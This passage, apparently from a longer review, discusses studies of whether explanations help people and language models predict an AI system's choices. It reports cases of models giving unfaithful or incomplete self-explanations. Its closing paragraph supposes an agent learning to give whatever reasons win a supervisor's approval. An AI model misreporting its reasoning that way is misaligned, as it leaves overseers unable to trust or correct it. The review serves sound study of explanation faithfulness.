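It is less clear that anticipating the user's choice caused the benefit. Explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the user's predicted choice were not significantly better than those that contrasted it with a random exercise (P = 0.09). For ordinary explanations, GPT-4 was given the exercise the AI had chosen but not the features that had favoured it. For contrastive ones, it was given differences that the program had calculated with the expert's weights. The contrastive explanations may also have taught people more because they contained more information about what determined the right answer.

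The comparison with people who had no AI is also a little too favourable to the AI groups. The researchers excluded people in those groups who got fewer than 20% of the answers right, and they don't report doing the same for the group without AI.

Of these decision-support experiments, this one comes closest to testing behaviour prediction. The same weights determined the right answers and the AI's correct recommendations, so someone who did well on the last five questions could also have predicted what the AI would usually recommend for those characters. But she could not have understood its mistakes. For these, the researchers had the AI recommend what untrained people would choose, while the program still used the expert's weights to find the advantages for its contrastive explanations. Those explanations were therefore unfaithful whenever the AI was wrong.

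How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. This result, like the earlier experiment with photographs of meals, is a reason not to rely on people's own ratings of an AI's help.

### A robot that adopts the user's values

In the studies described so far, the system's objective was to give the right answer. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) studied recommendations where the right answer depends on the person's priorities. A soldier searches 40 sites for gunmen. Before each one, a robot recommends either going straight in or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured vehicle. Going in unprotected reduces the soldier's health if there is a gunman inside, and waiting takes time. The robot and the participant each have their own weights for health and time, and neither set is the true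 one.

Each participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot. One version assumed that the participant shared its weights. Another estimated the participant's weights from her choices and used them to predict her behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third, adaptive version adopted her estimated weights as its own. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robot's initial estimates came from what earlier participants had valued. In the second, with 24 students, the robot started with no information about what people value.

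In the second experiment, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.65 for the adaptive robot, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 for the other two. Participants followed about 36 of the adaptive robot's 40 recommendations, compared with 28 or 29 for the others, and reported a lower workload with it. All these differences were significant. The performance score combined remaining health and time using each participant's stated priorities. It did not differ significantly between robots, perhaps because participants already had enough information to decide well without them.

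In the first experiment, trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three versions, and performance again did not differ significantly. The robots' priorities were probably close to most participants' already, so adapting made little difference. Participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that didn't learn (P = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive robot's changes may have made it seem less predictable, but they did not test how well participants could predict what it would do.

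A participant could in principle have worked out the robot's weights from its recommendations. Suppose an unprotected encounter with a gunman costs as much health as the vehicle costs time, in the robot's units, and ignore any effect of its advice on later trust. A robot with a weight of w on health and 1 − w on time then recommends the vehicle when the chance of a gunman, p, satisfies

wp > 1 − w

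If the robot advises going straight in when p is 0.6 and waiting when p is 0.7, its weight on health must be between about 0.59 and 0.63. But in the experiment, participants couldn't see all the information the robot had about the threats, so they couldn't know exactly what value of p it was using. The robot also gave no reasons for its recommendations.

The researchers never asked participants what they thought the robot valued, so greater trust in the adaptive robot doesn't show that anyone identified its weights. A participant could trust it because it kept recommending what she would have done anyway. In the scouting game, by contrast, players with explanations understood the scouts better but did not trust them more.

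*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a chapter by the same four researchers, reports the second experiment again along with simulations. The simulations suggest that trust is a poor guide to whether a robot shares a person's values. When gunmen were rare, simulated people trusted robots whose priorities differed from theirs. When a person and a robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though they had the same priorities. The robot recommended the vehicle because of the risk, but the person judged the advice by what happened, and using the vehicle at an empty site seemed like a waste of time.

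In the human experiments, participants moved a slider before each mission to show how much they valued health compared with time. After each mission, they could have used a second slider to estimate how the robot weighed the two. Their estimates would be most informative for the two versions of the robot that kept their own weights, because a participant whose priorities differed from the robot's couldn't answer correctly by reporting her own.

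## Tests of language models' explanations of their own answers

The robot that advised soldiers whether to wait for an armoured vehicle never gave its reasons, and a scout's reasons came directly from its planner. A language model can give reasons for anything it writes, but they may not match what determined its answer. Researchers also have no list of the model's true reasons to check them against.

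Many researchers get around this by planting a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation is unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models increasingly ignore such hints, so the test has little to detect. They and others instead use the counterfactual cases described earlier. An observer reads a model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

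The first answer resembles a proposal because it gives the model's choice without the reasons. It is easier to interpret than a scout's route in one way, since an observer who reads "yes" knows that the rejected alternative was "no". But unlike a robot's proposal, it usually doesn't commit the model to any further action. An estimate of a house's price or a diagnosis of heart disease also reveals little about a system's goals. An answer to a moral dilemma is closer to a proposal, because the model has to choose between outcomes that people value differently.

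### What explanations add for a model that reads them

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets call for a prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes, an employee will soon leave or someone earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Five language models acted as observers.

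Explanations improved the observers' average accuracy for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Cases where all five observers were wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
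| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 31% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

More capable models did not always explain themselves better. Among the Qwen models, explanations from larger models improved predictions more, but the largest improvement among all 18 models came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The Qwen models' private reasoning was about five times as long as the explanations they wrote for users, but it improved predictions less.

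The gain also varied by subject, averaging 43% on the diabetes cases but only 6% on the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions significantly worse. Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in many ways, including difficulty. Still, the dilemmas are the only dataset in which a model's answers directly reflect its values, so the average gain across all seven datasets probably overstates how well explanations reveal those values.

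Explanations were also less useful for cases that differed more from the original. Mayne and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen 3 32B, by allowing up to one, three or five features to change. This limits how much explanations help supervisors, who most need to predict a system's behavior in unfamiliar situations.

Explanations raised the two strongest observers' accuracy by about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. The two strongest already predicted 78% or 79% of answers correctly without an explanation, while the others predicted 65% to 68%. With explanations, the two strongest still got about one prediction in six wrong.

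Much of the improvement may come from cases in which the model's answer stayed the same. Without an explanation, the observers expected too many changes. As an observer, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 39% of these cases, and explanations cut this to 20%. That reduction alone would account for its entire gain if the models kept their answers in about 65% of cases. An explanation can legitimately help here, for instance by showing that the model's answer does not depend on the feature that changed. But any text that made an observer predict fewer changes could have the same benefit. Separate scores for the cases in which the answer changed would show how much explanations help an observer anticipate a change.

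### Explanations written by another model

Mayne and colleagues addressed part of this doubt with the control described earlier, which replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations were significantly better in all five families, but the replacements still provided between 88% and 95% of the normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with replacements. For the Gemma models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. The advantage of a model's own explanation was roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

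An example shows where this advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly emphasised that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet emphasised that her salary and position were low for her age and bachelor's degree. In the changed case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's. The first answer was compatible with both sets of priorities, as a proposed route can suit several value functions, but the explanations let observers distinguish them.

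Such cases must be fairly rare, or the replacements would have done much worse. Models from different companies may usually rely on similar considerations, which would make another model's explanation a good guess at the right one. Or most of the benefit may come from general knowledge about heart disease or salaries rather than information about the particular model. Either way, a positive gain doesn't show that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

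Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. The Gemma models don't write out private reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading it. But a model may explain itself slightly better than other models can explain it because the same habits shape its answers and its explanations. Similarly, a person who worries about money will tend to mention money when she explains her decisions, whether or not she can observe her own thinking.

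### When every observer was wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted incorrectly after reading it. They report rates ranging from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

The label is stronger than the definition, which doesn't require that observers would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict. The researchers also collected only one answer to each question, so an observer could be wrong because the model happened to give an answer it would rarely repeat. The rate can also miss harm, since an explanation that misleads four observers out of five doesn't count. A better measure of harm would be how often an explanation turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one.

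In one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation listed her executive job as the dominant factor and discussed the pay gap between men and women, but mentioned neither race nor marital status. When the description changed to a black, divorced woman with the same job, hours and education, Sonnet predicted that she earned less. At least one of the two omitted features apparently affected its answer, but the case can't show which because both changed at once.

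The study found little sign overall that models hide their use of characteristics such as race and sex. In the income cases, changes in race, sex or age made a highly misleading explanation no more likely, while a change in education made it about 1.6 times as likely. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used relevant information than admitting to prejudice, although individual cases like Sonnet's may not show up in an average like this.

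For every Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini model, explanations helped more when the model had reported high confidence in its answer than when it had reported medium confidence. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 17 percentage points at high confidence and 9 at medium confidence. Across all 18 models, however, high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct.

### A principle that failed in the next dilemma

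In one of the car dilemmas, the car can continue straight into a barrier and kill its four male occupants, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight. It explained that swerving would create a new danger for people outside the car, and that keeping to the current course "is generally preferred over swerving". Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders and left everything else the same. The stated principle applied equally to this version, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

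The explanation may have been partly true but incomplete. Suppose the model gives weight a to staying on course, which covers every reason it gave, and weight g to saving the women. In the first dilemma, going straight achieves both aims and scores a + g, while swerving scores 0. In the second, going straight scores a and swerving scores g. If a is 1 and g is 2, the model goes straight the first time (3 against 0) and swerves the second time (2 against 1). In this case, the principle did count in favour of going straight, but the explanation left out saving the women, which counted for more. An observer who knew only about a would predict "straight" both times.

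The first dilemma could not have revealed this, because both considerations favoured the same choice. It resembles the easy map in the earlier example, on which robots with quite different weights all propose the same route. In the second dilemma the considerations conflict, so the model's choice reveals much more about its values than its explanation did.

But each model answered each version only once, so the different answers could be due to chance. A model with no preference that picked at random would give different answers half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 also went straight in the first dilemma, citing a principle of "not taking active measures", and then swerved in the second. This makes a preference for saving women more plausible, but the researchers chose the example from thousands of cases because it was striking. Asking each model both questions 30 times would show whether the preference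 is stable. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 said that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to choose something. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether such an explanation is faithful unless they ask the question repeatedly.

### Tests with human readers

All the observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly. For each item, they read a yes-or-no general-knowledge question and the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4). They then predicted its answer to a follow-up question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Later, they saw the same items again with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

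Participants' accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, so they were still wrong more than a third of the time. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, which on the scale's labels is a move from "moderately confident" to more than "confident".

| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
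| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |
| An "if" clause changed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| The researchers added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| A related word replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| A weaker or stronger word replaced one such as "all" | 82% | 84% |

The overall rise amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may not reflect any real improvement. Hong and Roth report no significance test for it. If more than about 50 predictions switched between right and wrong, a net gain of 14 could easily be due to chance, even before allowing for each person having answered many questions.

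The increase in confidence is much larger, but the explanation may not have caused all of it. Everyone saw the explanation on their second attempt, so some of the extra confidence may have come from familiarity with the question. The study's written guidelines also describe the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question, when it was for the first, so anyone who took them literally had good reason to feel confident. A fairer test would give the versions with and without the explanation to different people, or have everyone make a second attempt and show explanations to only half.

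Even with these doubts, the gap is a serious concern, because a supervisor who feels sure she knows what a system will do has less reason to check it. If explanations increase her confidence much more than her accuracy, she may catch fewer mistakes than she would have without the explanations.

### When an explanation helps and when it distracts

Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction. Hong and Roth use these notes to show how people applied the explanations, though they selected the examples and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

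Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that covered the new case. In one example, GPT-4's explanation mentioned that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A participant inferred that few students in the US are guaranteed lunch at school and based their prediction on that.

Other explanations addressed the original circumstances but not the change. One participant read that something would be possible "if all conditions align", and then had to predict whether GPT-4 would answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 under different conditions. She couldn't, because the explanation didn't specify which conditions mattered. In a similar example from the study's instructions, GPT-4 answers that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because they have the wrong shape and weight, serve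 a different purpose and would probably be damaged. The follow-up question is what would happen if someone modified the Oscars to match the pins in size, shape and weight. This removes some of GPT-4's reasons but not others. A reader can't predict the new answer without knowing whether the remaining reasons are enough to rule out the Oscars, and the explanation doesn't indicate how much each reason matters.

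A detail that sounds relevant in an explanation can also distract people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would consider police officers to be in danger, and switched from a correct prediction to an incorrect one, because the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer about police officers.

Many follow-up questions were so similar to the first that people predicted the same answer. They were often right, and the explanation confirmed what they already thought. This could increase their confidence without improving their accuracy, since those predictions were already right. But it can't justify the whole increase in confidence, because people remained wrong about so many of the other questions.

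### Why the two studies differ

The people in Hong and Roth's study gained 2 percentage points, or about 5% of the room for improvement, while the observers in the study by Mayne and colleagues gained 11% to 37%. The most obvious difference is that Hong and Roth's participants were people, while Mayne and colleagues' observers were language models. Hong and Roth also tested two language models as judges, and the models' accuracy rose much more than the people's did, by about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1.

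However, people always had to guess, whereas the judges could decline for lack of information, which counted as a wrong prediction. Explanations made the judges decline less often, and this accounts for much of their gain. In one condition, GPT-4.1 made a prediction for 77% of the questions without explanations and 92% with them. Its accuracy on all questions rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. If a coin toss had settled the questions it declined, the gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15. That is still more than people gained, but by a smaller margin than reported. The detailed results also contain some errors, since a few rows report more correct predictions than predictions made.

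The subject matter probably contributed too. The heart disease dataset describes every patient by the same features, so an explanation of how the model weighs chest pain and age is also useful for the next patient. But each question in Hong and Roth's study depended on particular facts, such as whether a zoo in Washington keeps harbour seals. Those facts may be of little use for a different question, and a person then has to guess what else the model knows.

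Even within a single study, the change in people's accuracy ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 6, depending on how the follow-up questions were made. Follow-up questions that altered the original case also led observers into different mistakes in different studies. Observers in the study by Mayne and colleagues expected the model's answer to change too often, and explanations made them more willing to predict that it would stay the same. Hong and Roth's judges tended to repeat the model's first answer, and explanations made them more willing to depart from it, especially when it was wrong. An explanation's measured value therefore depends partly on which mistakes people tend to make on the questions used.

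The explained models are a less likely reason for the difference. GPT-4, from 2023, is older than all 18 models, but Gemma 3 4B had the largest gain despite being far smaller than the leading models.

A gain for a model that reads explanations is weak evidence of a gain for people. In Hong and Roth's study, the weaker judge and the people made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would produce agreement about half the time. A language model also processes the whole explanation every time, whereas the people judging meals in the experiment by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues seem to have skipped explanations that took effort. Mayne and colleagues have released their cases and code, so other researchers could give some of the same pairs to people. The results would be much easier to compare if one group saw explanations, another did not, and everyone had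 to make a prediction.

### Results with newer models

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used newer models as observers, including Claude Opus 4.8, and replaced examination-style questions with surprising behaviour from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number it could return. When the researchers' system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. Repeating each version many times deals with the problem of chance that affects the car dilemma.

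The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train two models to predict whether a given change would alter their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on kinds of conversation absent from their training. But Opus 4.8 predicted about as well just by reading the conversation, so a self-explanation may add little for an observer that capable.

When models were trained to write better explanations, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found only that strong observers gained less. If the new result also holds for people, it would matter most for experts, who might have predicted the model's behaviour better without the explanation.

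Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about their own and each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This result may be compatible with that of Mayne and colleagues. Their outside model was explaining its own matching answer and knew nothing about the other model, whereas Qwen and Llama had each learned from many examples of the other's behaviour. With enough examples, an outsider may learn to predict a system as well as the system predicts itself. People might too, but they would need far more time than a language model to study that many examples.

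The same study warns against relying on tests with planted hints. It cites a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 points on more general ones. A model can apparently learn to mention hints without becoming much better at explaining itself in other situations.

Karvonen and colleagues used no human observers. A limited search found no later experiment that tested whether people predict newer models' behavior better when they see the models' own explanations.

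### Agents at work

Predicting a yes-or-no answer is much simpler than supervising an agent that browses websites or edits files for hours. The supervisor has to anticipate a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next, and may read dozens of plans and reasons in a day. A limited search found no study that measured how well a displayed plan, with or without reasons, helped people supervising a deployed agent predict its next action or infer its priorities.

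Researchers could test how well supervisors predict an agent's actions by pausing it before some of them and asking what it will do next. One group of supervisors would see only the agent's plan, and another would also see its reasons. Pauses would be most informative when the plan has gone wrong, such as when a website rejects a payment, because the supervisor then has to know what the agent will sacrifice to finish the task. The researchers would need a separate test of whether supervisors understand the agent's priorities. For example, they could ask a supervisor whether the agent would rather miss a deadline or exceed a budget, and then put the agent in a situation that forces one or the other.

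Explanations from such agents might also be less faithful than those in the existing tests. Mayne and colleagues studied models that had no clear reason to misreport how they reached an answer, and leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to hide its reasoning. An agent that is rewarded for finishing tasks but needs a supervisor's approval for each step could learn to give whatever reasons get its steps approved.
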